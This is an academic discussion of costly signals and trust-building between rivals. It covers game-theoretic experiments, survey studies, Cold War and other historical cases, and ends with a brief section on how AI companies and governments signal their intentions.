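| Trust (t) | α = 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
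|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Some untrustworthy players imitate | Types separate | Types separate | Everyone defects |
| 1/2 | Both types open by cooperating | Both types open by cooperating | Types separate | Types separate |
| 2/3 | Both types open by cooperating | Both types open by cooperating | Both types open by cooperating | Types separate |

In the model, trustworthy players open with cooperation in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception is borderline, because at trust of 1/3 a trustworthy player is indifferent to stakes of exactly 2. In 14 combinations, the model also predicts that every trustworthy pair cooperates in the main exchange.

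Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation because they reasoned that if the model failed even then, it would be unlikely to explain behaviour outside the laboratory. In preliminary trials with trust of 1/3 only, reassurance succeeded far less often than predicted and worked best at lower stakes than predicted, so they added the two higher levels of trust.

### What the gestures revealed

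The results supported Kydd's central prediction. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the main exchange when the opening stakes (α) were intermediate, and least when α was 0.2 or 2. Across all levels of trust combined, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6.

Differences in how the two types behaved can explain this pattern. Trustworthy players opened with cooperation about equally often at stakes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Untrustworthy players' opening cooperation fell sharply when the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, then more slowly. The gap between the two types was widest at intermediate stakes. Cooperative gestures at high stakes were convincing but rare, and many of the more common gestures at low stakes came from untrustworthy players.

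Trustworthy players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half of all players were trustworthy, which is the average of the three trust levels, a cooperative signal at the lowest stakes was at most 1.5 times as likely to come from a trustworthy player as from an untrustworthy one. At the highest stakes, it was more than five times as likely.

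With the same ratios, a player whose trust starts at 1/3 would raise it to no more than 0.43 after seeing the smallest gesture, still below the threshold of one half, and to about 0.74 after seeing the largest. These figures are rough because the ratios combine all three trust levels, but they show how much the size of the gesture mattered.

Yoder and Haynes found that cooperative gestures removed more of a player's doubt about the other player when the stakes were higher. They measured the share of remaining doubt that a gesture removed, so a rise in confidence from 1/3 to 2/3 counts the same as one from 2/3 to 5/6, because both halve the doubt. After both players had opened with cooperation, trustworthy players were also more likely to cooperate again if the opening stakes had been higher.

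These results are evidence against the strongest form of offensive realism, in which states can learn nothing useful from each other's conduct. They also suggest a limit to the advice to start small. When the opening exchange was set at a fifth of the main stakes, trustworthy players were willing to risk it, but so were untrustworthy ones. Opening at 40 to 100 percent of the main stakes (α between 0.4 and 1) worked better.

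### Why trustworthy pairs still failed

Even so, cooperation was much rarer than Kydd's model predicts. With trust of 2/3, the model predicts that every trustworthy pair will cooperate in the main exchange at all six stakes, but the highest cooperation rate was 54%, when α was 1. With trust of 1/3, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at stakes from 0.4 to 1.

Kydd claimed that trustworthy states can reassure each other however low their trust is. In the experiment, lower trust made trustworthy players less likely to open with cooperation, and trustworthy pairs did significantly better at a trust level of 2/3 than at either lower level. Yoder and Haynes reject his claim as a description of how people behave, but note that the result does not refute the model's logic. The range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls, so ordinary mistakes should do more damage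 when trust is low.

By that reasoning, the result at a trust of 1/3 is discouraging, because the range there still leaves plenty of room for error. The experiment did not test a trust of 0.1, where the range is much narrower, but if most trustworthy pairs fail with the wider range, few are likely to succeed with the narrower one.

Part of the failure arises because moderate caution in individuals can prevent mutual cooperation in most pairs. Yoder and Haynes used how often participants actually cooperated to work out when a trustworthy player should have opened with cooperation. In those conditions, trustworthy players defected 43.4% of the time. If each member of a pair cooperates with probability 0.566, independently of the other, both cooperate in only about 32% of pairs.

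Players also have reason to be cautious when they expect others to be. A player whose trust is 2/3 should cooperate in the main exchange only if trustworthy partners do so at least 75% of the time, which makes the overall chance that the partner cooperates one half (2/3 × 0.75). In the experiment's best case, both partners cooperated in 54% of pairs, which implies that only about 73% of trustworthy players cooperated if partners chose independently. The true figure was probably lower, because partners had seen the same opening moves and their choices were probably linked. Without more evidence about the partner, cooperating was therefore slightly worse on average than not cooperating, even at high trust. This helps to explain why the size of the opening gesture mattered at trust of 2/3, where the model predicts that both types will open with cooperation at most stakes and that players will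 learn nothing from it.

But other players' caution did not fully justify defecting. When trust was 2/3 and stakes were 0.6, opening with cooperation earned 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for opening with defection. Yoder and Haynes accept that some players may have disliked risk, but they put more weight on pessimism because cooperators and defectors differed in their beliefs. Among trustworthy players who should have opened with cooperation, those who did raised their trust by an average of 0.254 after seeing their partner cooperate, while those who defected raised theirs by only 0.189. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

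This comparison is limited because players stated their beliefs after making their opening move. Some defectors may have played down a partner's gesture to justify their own move, which would make their pessimism partly a result of defecting. The lower accuracy of their guesses matters either way, because players carried these beliefs into the main exchange.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of only some people. They cite an earlier experiment from which Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw drew the same conclusion. If they are right, the success of a gesture depends partly on who receives it. Players did not change their behaviour much as they gained experience during a session, although some played the game more than 40 times.

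### Senders, receivers and talk

Yoder and Haynes call a signal *objectively credible* if trustworthy players are more likely to send it, and *subjectively credible* to the extent that receivers change their beliefs in response. A model of rational states treats the two as the same, but they differed in the laboratory. Receivers could have learned a good deal from a costly signal, yet many remained unsure.

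Quek (2016) found in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* that receivers can interpret a costly signal differently from how senders mean it. A government may therefore fail to reassure another state even by sacrificing more. A sender that knows how much it sacrificed may expect the receiver to be impressed, then take the receiver's continued doubt as a sign of bad faith. This is the private misunderstanding that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, and it can arise even if the receiver saw exactly what the sender did.

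Talk might close some of the gap, but players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment could communicate only through their moves. The GRIT experiments suggest that it helps to explain a concession as well as make it. Another experiment, based on Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, found that communication made participants less likely to choose strategies that lead to one, even in a version where an arms race was the model's only equilibrium without communication. This agrees with the theory, in which talk can help in that game. Governments usually combine explanations with gestures of different sizes, but no comparable experiment has yet done so in Kydd's game.

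### Surveys about real rivals

In a laboratory game, players have no history with each other and no country to defend. Survey experiments restore both by asking citizens about a foreign state. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information about that state, then compare what the groups believe.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) used survey experiments in *The Price of Peace* to study American opinion about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the agreement, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Costly signals from Iran made Americans more trusting on average, but they also polarised opinion, because trust rose most among people already inclined to trust and least among the sceptics the signals were meant to reassure. Kertzer and his colleagues attribute this to *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to accept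 evidence that suits one's existing views and find fault with the rest.

Polarisation can also occur without bias. Suppose a concession is three times as likely to come from a trustworthy government as from an untrustworthy one. Under Bayes' rule, a citizen who sees a 50% chance that the government is trustworthy should raise that estimate to 75%, and one who sees a 5% chance should raise it to about 14%. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to about 61, although both have updated correctly. If they had started at 70% and 20%, the gap would have shrunk from 50 points to about 45.

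A sceptic may also have a good reason to give the same concession less weight. Someone who thinks that any Iranian government would have accepted inspections to escape sanctions should learn little from the fact that this one did. To establish bias, a study has to show that people judge the evidence differently because of the conclusion they want, not just that the gap between them widened. Whether or not sceptics are biased, a government trying to reassure a rival's public faces much the same practical problem. An average gain in trust may come mostly from people who needed no persuading and leave the opponents of a deal as firm as before.

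Patell and Guest cite Cebul and colleagues (2021) for the finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurance more credible. They suggest that others may be more willing to believe a state that has shown restraint before, and may also think it values its reputation too much to break a promise. Only the first reason involves the state's type. The second is a tied-hands cost, since an untrustworthy state would also lose a valuable reputation by cheating.

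Herz thought leaders could soften the security dilemma by looking at events from the rival's side. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested this idea on the public in China and the United States with parallel survey experiments. In both countries, they found the kind of reasoning that drives the security dilemma. Taking the rival's perspective reduced suspicion less than many scholars had supposed, and it could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their country's interests or identity.

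In the models, a frightened state may defect even if it is trustworthy. Perspective-taking could therefore backfire, because people who realise that the rival is frightened may become less willing to cooperate with it. To make them more willing, perspective-taking would have to change how they interpret the rival's past conduct, for example by showing that a new missile base could be a response to one their own country had built.

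### From participants to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that using students strengthens their evidence for Kydd's basic mechanism. Governments have more experience with such problems and should make fewer errors, so if students respond to the size of a gesture, officials probably do too. By the same argument, officials might cooperate more than the students did and come closer to the model's predictions. Yoder and Haynes think the low rates of cooperation should still worry optimists, because many participants were studying economics at a well-regarded university and were probably better than most people at seeing what the game rewarded.

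Officials may differ from students in more than the quality of their judgement. Yoder and Haynes cite Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), who found that students and military officers made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. The officers were more reluctant to do nothing, and they collected less information before deciding. Yoder and Haynes reply that those participants responded to realistic foreign policy scenarios, and that an abstract game with fixed payments leaves less room for such differences.

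Governments also decide in groups. Of the experiments covered here, only Lindskold and Collins's compared groups with individuals, and GRIT worked about equally well on both. This is mildly encouraging for GRIT, but the groups in the experiment had no rival ministries, elections or intelligence services.

Reassurance was easier in the laboratory than it is between states. Players knew the exact chance that their partner was trustworthy and that their partner had been told the same figure. They saw every opening move correctly and knew what counted as cooperation. A government has to estimate all of this, and the models of misread acts show how much damage a small error can do. If trustworthy students often failed without these obstacles, removing them would not guarantee that governments succeed.

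The experiment is least informative about disastrous betrayals. A betrayed player earned nothing from the main exchange and moved on to another partner, whereas a betrayed government might lose a war. People may weigh evidence differently when they face that kind of loss than when a dollar is at stake. An experiment with small payments cannot show whether they would examine a gesture more carefully or stop taking chances altogether.

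Citizens who read about Iran in a survey face no consequences for being wrong and have no access to secret intelligence, so their answers are a poor guide to how a foreign ministry would judge the same concession. The answers are better evidence about the domestic politics of reassurance, because a leader who needs a legislature or voters to approve an agreement has to persuade people like the respondents. Even for this purpose, surveys are limited because they usually record opinion soon after people read a short text, before opposing politicians have had weeks to argue about the agreement.

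## What historical cases show

American leaders had little trust in Moscow when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, Ronald Reagan had said that Soviet leaders claimed the right to lie and cheat for their cause. Reagan at first thought Gorbachev was "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals", according to *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016). But in Red Square in May 1988, he said he no longer saw the Soviet Union as an evil empire.

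As Soviet leader, Gorbachev made a series of concessions, each announced in advance and most of them larger than the last, much as GRIT recommends. Scholars who believe in costly signals often treat this as their best case, though they disagree about which concessions changed American minds. Sceptics doubt that the concessions revealed anything about Soviet intentions, since a hostile government that had run out of money might have made them too.

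### The test moratorium

Washington dismissed Gorbachev's early gestures. In April 1985 he announced a freeze on the deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe. *The Russian Easter Overture*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called this "colossal gall", because the Soviet Union had begun deploying such missiles six years before NATO and already had more than 400 in service. The offer did contain a concession, since Moscow had previously insisted that NATO have no such missiles. But a freeze would also have preserved a Soviet lead, which a hostile government would have liked as much as a peaceful one.

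In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would not resume before January. He invited the United States to join. Reagan refused, saying that the Soviet Union was ahead in modernising its weapons. *Reagan not ready yet*, a news report, quotes him as willing to consider a permanent halt once the United States had caught up. He also invited Soviet experts to watch an American test in Nevada. Each leader's offer suited his own weapons programme, since Gorbachev proposed a pause when his side was, by Reagan's account, ahead, and Reagan offered to let the Soviets observe tests that he meant to continue.

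A government that has just finished a round of tests gives up little by pausing for five months, and it can resume whenever it likes. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy Soviet leaderships and 75% of untrustworthy ones would have announced such a pause. An American official who thought there was a 20% chance that the leadership was trustworthy should then have raised that estimate only to 23%. Officials could also see another motive in the timing. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium in August 1986, analysts at FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign media, judged that he was appealing mainly to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

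Gorbachev repeatedly extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted until February 1987 while American tests continued. A hostile government would have found eighteen months of one-sided restraint harder to accept than five. In December 1985 Gorbachev also offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the moratorium, an offer that would have been much less attractive to a government that planned to cheat. Time reported that the Reagan administration, which had called the moratorium propaganda, suddenly began to listen, because Soviet governments had refused for 25 years to let foreigners near their most sensitive military sites.

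The administration still refused to stop testing, but its refusal is poor evidence of what it believed about Gorbachev. A White House spokesman said that the United States and its allies needed to conduct tests in the near future, and a government that wants to test its own weapons will turn down a moratorium even if it trusts the other side.

Some of the scepticism, though, would have persisted whatever the Soviet Union did. Wheeler and colleagues describe officials in Reagan's first term who assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating on its treaties even when they had no direct evidence, and who took apparent compliance as a disguise. Their reasoning is sound if hostile governments always imitate honest ones, so their mistake, if they made one, was to assume that imitation requires no sacrifice.

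In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The first of the plan's three stages would have halved strategic weapons and removed medium-range missiles from Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, he always believed that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda. The proposal committed him to nothing until others agreed, so it did little to show that his intentions were benign.

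### Dissidents and domestic reform

In December 1986 Gorbachev allowed Andrei Sakharov to return to Moscow. Sakharov, a nuclear physicist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, had spent almost seven years in internal exile for criticising the government. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe critics. Over the next two years the authorities also let far more Soviet Jews emigrate, a change the CIA called remarkable. Under *glasnost*, a policy of openness, editors and film-makers could criticise Stalin and, later, the existing system. Under *perestroika*, or restructuring, new laws permitted some private business and gave state firms more say over what they produced.

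These reforms reduced the Communist Party's control over what citizens could say, read and earn. They exposed the country to little foreign danger, because the United States could do little to exploit steps such as the release of a physicist. According to the model of domestic policy as a signal, governments can risk such steps even when trust is very low.

A hostile Soviet leadership would have had more reason to adopt some of Gorbachev's reforms than others. Perestroika could have helped an expansionist government pay for its army, but such a government would have had much less reason to free its critics or let newspapers write about military spending. Emigration was also harder to reverse than the release of dissidents, since the government could have arrested Sakharov again but could not easily have recalled tens of thousands of emigrants.

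Several Western officials said that the reforms had changed their view of Soviet foreign policy. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, grew more willing to discuss human rights and then to change the system. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs and later his ambassador in Moscow, thought this did more than anything else to convince Shultz that he and Shevardnadze had compatible goals. Margaret Thatcher told reporters in 1987 that the reforms promised progress in arms talks as well. But these officials already wanted to work with Gorbachev. A senior CIA analyst recalled that until late 1988 sceptics could argue that the country would drift back to its old ways. He said that after the party conference and dismissals of that summer and autumn, nobody could plausibly call the reforms mere talk.

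### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev made it possible with several concessions. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's planned missile defence. He then agreed to scrap the newly deployed SS-23, although the Soviet military said its range was under 500 kilometres. In June he accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he agreed to give up the remaining missiles in both Asia and Europe. The Soviet Union had to destroy nearly four times as many warheads as the United States, according to *The INF Treaty*, an article published soon after the signing.

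Some scholars regard these concessions as militarily meaningless because the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range weapons that could hit the same targets. The Soviet Union also gained the removal of American missiles in West Germany that could reach its territory within minutes, which any Soviet government would have valued. The warhead count alone is therefore weak evidence of Soviet intentions.

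The inspections are better evidence. Gorbachev had already accepted inspectors in 1986, at a Stockholm conference on military activities in Europe, over the objections of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. Wheeler and colleagues report that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of state treason at Politburo meetings. The generals' opposition suggests that inspection carried a real risk in Soviet eyes, and a leadership that shared their view of the United States would probably have refused it.

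Gorbachev also took a political risk. By 1987 Reagan's party had lost the Senate, and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him. Even if Reagan was sincere, he might not have been able to deliver the larger agreement on long-range weapons that Gorbachev wanted next. If the talks had failed, Soviet hardliners could have held Gorbachev's unrewarded concessions against him.

The United States gave few comparable concessions in return. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, said the administration instead followed three rules. It would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and it would not boast when Gorbachev gave way. Wheeler and colleagues argue that this restraint was enough to persuade Gorbachev that further concessions would be safe. In their account, he accepted inspection because he had come to trust Reagan at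 the Geneva and Reykjavik summits, so trust came before verification as well as after it.

In his 2005 book, Kydd called the treaty the "first important costly signal" of benign Soviet intentions. The Senate approved it in May 1988, and Reagan made his remark in Red Square a few days later. American trust still had limits. Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office, but the Defense Department and White House staff slowed the negotiations.

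### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, about a tenth of the total, regardless of what NATO did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and reduce its forces there by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Until then, Moscow had insisted that NATO match any cuts in conventional forces in Europe. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), Gorbachev decided to act unilaterally only in late October, after consulting a handful of advisers. Thousands of officers faced early retirement or temporary housing. The Archive argues that his handling of these officers contributed to the military's later hostility to him, which culminated in the attempted coup of 1991.

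Gorbachev promised to withdraw tank divisions, assault troops and river-crossing equipment, which an army needs to attack westwards but can largely do without if it only means to defend itself. This choice of forces was better evidence of benign intent than the size of the cuts. Money could account for part of the decision, since a hostile government with a failing economy might also cut a tenth of a very large army. Soviet conventional forces in Europe would also still outnumber NATO's afterwards.

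Gorbachev withheld the Soviet military spending figures, so Western governments had to assess his cuts without knowing the level he was cutting from. On 3 November he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figures would ruin the new foreign policy.

The records show how far American officials differed. Two weeks before Gorbachev's speech, an intelligence estimate concluded that Moscow preferred mutual reductions. It allowed that Moscow might withdraw some troops for political effect, for example from Hungary, but warned that the Soviets might present a reorganisation meant to make units fight better as a unilateral cut. While Gorbachev was speaking, Douglas MacEachin of the CIA was testifying to a Senate committee in closed session. He admitted that if his analysts had predicted a week earlier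 that Moscow would cut 500,000 troops, people would have told them they were crazy.

Reagan took the announcement more seriously than much of the incoming government did. When a reporter asked about the Soviet proposal, he replied that it was a decision rather than a proposal, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1988). Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's incoming national security adviser, considered the speech mostly rhetoric and feared that the goodwill it created would weaken the West. Some members of Bush's administration suspected a scheme to divide the United States from its allies, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's introduction to an intelligence memorandum, *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*.

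In a later intelligence estimate, some analysts thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space and would return to confrontation once the economy recovered, while others saw a lasting change in Soviet aims. Bush ordered a policy review that took months, and he did not meet Gorbachev again until December 1989. The National Security Archive believes this delay lost at least a year of arms reductions. It bases that judgement on Soviet documents Bush could not have read, so the delay may have been a reasonable mistake.

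### Afghanistan and Eastern Europe

Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988 and completed their withdrawal on 15 February 1989, the date Moscow had promised. The retreat hurt Soviet prestige and left an allied government to fight without Soviet troops. But an aggressive leadership might also have abandoned a war that had killed some 15,000 Soviet soldiers without producing a victory. The withdrawal was therefore better evidence that Gorbachev kept to a timetable than that his intentions were benign. In December 1988 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Pakistan's ambassador that he expected the Soviets to meet the deadline. He still dismissed Gorbachev's proposals for a ceasefire and peacekeepers, and thought desperation was behind Moscow's approaches to the Afghan opposition.

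Eastern Europe was a far harder test. Gorbachev had told the United Nations that every country must be free to choose its own system, but this commitment was untested until a country chose to leave communism. In 1989 Poland formed a government led by non-communists, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germany's rulers lost control of the Berlin Wall. Soviet forces had crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers stationed in the region stayed in their barracks.

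When it gave up control of Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union lost its alliance and the belt of communist states that had shielded it from the West since the late 1940s. It is hard to imagine a leadership that wanted to dominate Europe giving up the half it already controlled. By the autumn of 1989, Bush was saying that the world would be better off if perestroika succeeded, and he later proposed more than a dozen cooperative measures, including an end to some trade restrictions.

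### Choice or necessity

Kydd and supporters of the domestic-policy reading both think that Gorbachev's concessions reassured the West because an untrustworthy leadership would have been less willing to make them. They disagree about where the process began. Kydd starts with the INF Treaty and gives most of the credit to the foreign policy that followed. Supporters of the domestic-policy reading think that trust was too low for arms control in the early 1980s and that reforms at home had to raise it first. The dates partly support them, since by April 1986 American officials were debating whether the Soviet Union was really changing, and Gorbachev released Sakharov a year before the treaty. But he had accepted inspectors in the Stockholm agreement before that release, which suggests that a risky concession abroad was possible earlier than either account implies.

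Rosato rejects both versions. In *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his book on great powers' intentions, he argues that neither side came close to trusting the other, even in the last two years. In his view, the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to, while the United States continued. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth also argue that economic decline was the main cause of the Soviet retreat.

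If decline would have forced any Soviet leader to make the same concessions as Gorbachev, those concessions should not have raised anyone's trust. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation, and that some Politburo members urged Gorbachev to do so. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped him win support at home. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, likewise argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust.

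The economic explanation also fits some gestures better than others. Troops and the war in Afghanistan were expensive, so a government short of money had reason to cut back on both, whether its intentions were benign or hostile. Freeing Sakharov and letting Americans into missile factories saved almost no money.

A hypothetical calculation shows how two sensible officials could watch the same events and disagree for years. Both begin with trust of 0.2. One thinks Soviet leaders had a real choice each time, while the other thinks the economy forced most of their decisions. The invented ratios in the table are each official's estimates of how many times more likely a trustworthy leadership was to act as Gorbachev did than an untrustworthy one.

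| Event | Ratio if leaders had a choice | Resulting trust | Ratio if the economy forced them | Resulting trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | 1.2 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Domestic reforms | 2 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| INF Treaty | 3 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Troop cuts | 3 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| No intervention in Eastern Europe | 10 | 0.98 | 10 | 0.87 |

The first official passes the threshold of one half in 1987, and the second does not until 1989. Shultz and Scowcroft differed in roughly this way. Someone who thinks the Soviet Union was too poor to hold Eastern Europe would also lower the last ratio and might never reach the threshold.

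The United States could have kept competing whether or not it trusted Moscow. A government that sees a 90% chance that its rival is benign may still maintain its alliances to guard against the other 10%. Soviet decline also reassured the West, whatever Moscow's motives, because a country that could not pay for a war in Europe was less dangerous. That reassurance might last only until the Soviet Union recovered, so some American analysts worried about giving it a breathing space.

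### Sadat's visit to Jerusalem

In November 1977 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt told his parliament that he would go to the Israeli parliament to seek peace. Ten days later he landed in Israel, the first Arab leader to make an official visit. Egypt had attacked Israel by surprise only four years earlier. Sadat told the Israeli parliament that a psychological barrier of suspicion accounted for 70% of the conflict.

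Unlike Gorbachev, Sadat relied almost entirely on one gesture, his 1977 visit to Jerusalem. The visit was safer for Egypt than for Sadat himself. Israel could not have used it to gain a military advantage, so he could go without trusting Israel much. But he had broken the Arab refusal to recognise Israel, and he could not undo that. His foreign minister resigned in protest. The Arab League suspended Egypt after the peace treaty of 1979, and Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981.

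Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem was strong evidence that he did not want another war soon, because it alienated allies he would have needed to fight one. Just before the visit, Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, had publicly warned that Sadat might be preparing another deception like that of 1973. His suspicion was not absurd, because Sadat might have wanted Sinai back and better relations with Washington without giving up the idea of a later attack.

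Israeli and Egyptian envoys met secretly in Morocco two months before Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem, so Sadat had some idea of how Israel would receive him. The visit made Israelis willing to negotiate, but their security afterwards depended on Egypt being unable to move an army across Sinai unnoticed. Under the peace treaty, Israel returned Sinai in stages over three years, Egypt accepted strict limits on its forces there, and foreign observers monitored them.

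### Argentina and Brazil

For much of the 1970s Argentina and Brazil, both then under military rule, were developing nuclear technology that could have produced material for a bomb, and they refused to place it fully under international inspection. They signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation in 1980. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its president privately told Brazil's president. Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice before announcing its own enrichment capability in 1987.

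In July 1987 Argentina's civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, took his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, also a civilian, to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which outsiders had not been allowed to inspect. Sarney invited Alfonsín to the 1988 opening of Brazil's plant at Aramar. Further visits and technical exchanges followed. In 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did. Its inspectors from each country examine the other country's sites.

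A tour of an enrichment plant reveals how advanced the plant is, which a government hoping to surprise its neighbour with a bomb would want to conceal, but it cannot show what the owner intends to do with the uranium. The neighbour can also stop planning for the worst it had imagined. But the hosts chose what to show. Brazil's armed forces had been running a secret nuclear programme, and in 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force base that they had apparently dug for a nuclear test. Partners needed regular inspections and a full accounting of nuclear material to learn about sites that the government had not chosen to show them.

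The rivalry was also milder than the one between the superpowers. Argentina and Brazil had settled a bitter dispute over the use of the Paraná river in 1979, and Brazil had sympathized with Argentina during the Falklands War. The visits are therefore better evidence of how states can turn moderate trust into a verified agreement than of how they can start with almost no trust.

### NATO enlargement

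After 1989 many formerly communist states wanted to join NATO. Kydd applied the theory of trust to them in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001), arguing that only cooperative states are willing to meet the conditions for membership. In 1995 NATO published its expectations that candidates would have democratic governments, control their armed forces through civilians, treat minorities fairly and settle disputes with their neighbours peacefully.

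Suppose NATO membership is worth 10 to any candidate, but requires renouncing claims on a neighbour and protecting its minorities. Meeting these conditions means a loss of 4 for a government that has no designs on anyone and 12 for one that hopes to recover lost territory, so only the first will apply. Unlike burning money in public, this is a greater loss for the type that NATO wants to keep out. If membership were worth 15, both would apply, and meeting the conditions would no longer reveal anything about the candidate, although it would still settle the border dispute.

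Hungary signed treaties with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996 that confirmed their borders and promised to protect minorities. NATO invited Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic to join in 1997. It left out Slovakia, whose prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was undermining democratic institutions. NATO admitted Slovakia in 2004, after voters had replaced him.

NATO's membership conditions are effective only until a candidate joins. The founding treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, so a government that met the conditions reluctantly, or a later one with different aims, can abandon them at little risk. Viktor Orbán's governments weakened Hungary's courts and independent press after 2010, and Hungary remained a member.

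Kydd worried more about Russia. Enlargement could build trust among NATO members while destroying Russia's trust in the alliance, because Russia had to judge what sort of alliance would expand towards its border. If Russia initially saw a 50% chance that NATO was benign, and thought a benign NATO had a 60% chance of enlarging and a hostile one a 95% chance, enlargement would lower its trust to about 39%. Conditions that screened out aggressive candidates did little to prevent this, since Russia feared the alliance as a whole. To limit the damage, NATO declared in 1997 that it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons on the new members' territory.

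Russian leaders objected to NATO enlargement from early on and did so repeatedly. In 1994 Boris Yeltsin warned that Europe risked falling into a "cold peace". It is difficult to establish how much trust enlargement itself destroyed, because NATO began bombing Yugoslavia twelve days after the first three new members joined in March 1999. Russia opposed the bombing, which the Security Council had not authorised, as fiercely as it opposed enlargement. Scholars still dispute whether enlargement helped cause Russia's later wars against its neighbours or whether Russian ambitions would have led to them anyway.

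### Reading the record

Historians of reassurance tend to study rivalries that ended well, which makes conciliatory gestures look more effective than they are. Suppose governments try a gesture in fifty rivalries and trust grows in ten of them. Someone who studies only those ten will find a gesture before every success and miss the forty that failed. If trust also grew in a fifth of the rivalries without a gesture, the gestures made no difference.

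Failed signals are therefore as useful to study as successful ones. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million, more than twice the size of the 1988 cut. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. The size of a cut evidently does not determine whether a rival believes in it. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) compares Cold War signals that succeeded with others that failed.

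Failures are harder to interpret, because a refusal to cooperate may have been correct. Larson's *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997) defines a missed opportunity as a case in which both sides would have preferred some available agreement to none. To identify one, a historian needs evidence of what each government really wanted, which usually emerges only when both countries open their archives.

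Whether two states reach an agreement is poor evidence of whether they trust each other. They may sign a treaty because inspectors make cheating pointless, or because one of them cannot afford to compete. They may also trust each other and still fail to agree, as when the United States wanted to keep testing its weapons. Officials' private writings and conversations from the time are a better guide to their beliefs, because officials did not yet know how events would turn out.

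Memoirs are less reliable than records made at the time. In his memoirs, published in the 1990s, Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone and praised Shultz's sincerity. But soon after the meeting, he complained to the Politburo that Shultz brought nothing new and was too close to the arms industry. Much of the evidence that Gorbachev trusted Reagan after Reykjavik comes from later recollections by him and his aides, so it deserves similar caution.

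Private records have their own distortions. MacEachin told the senators that even if his agency had studied whether the Soviet political system might change, it could not have published the result, and that people would have called for him to be fired if it had. Some of the doubt in American intelligence estimates may therefore reflect what analysts thought their superiors would accept. A change of mind is most convincing when it appears in the papers of someone who had resisted it and had nothing to gain by admitting it.

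## Reassurance about AI among governments and companies

Governments and AI companies have made many promises about how they will build and use advanced AI, but they have given up little to make those promises believable. In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET study, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI. They pointed out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may not want what their governments want. A rival state therefore has to judge the intentions of both.

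One of CSET's examples is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a product of similar ability. CSET classed the revenue that Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. A company that cared only about revenue would have been less willing to wait, so the delay was some evidence that Anthropic had other motives. But outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or its product was not ready. The delay also ended once a competitor had released its product, so it is better evidence that Anthropic did not want to start a race than that it would stay out of one.

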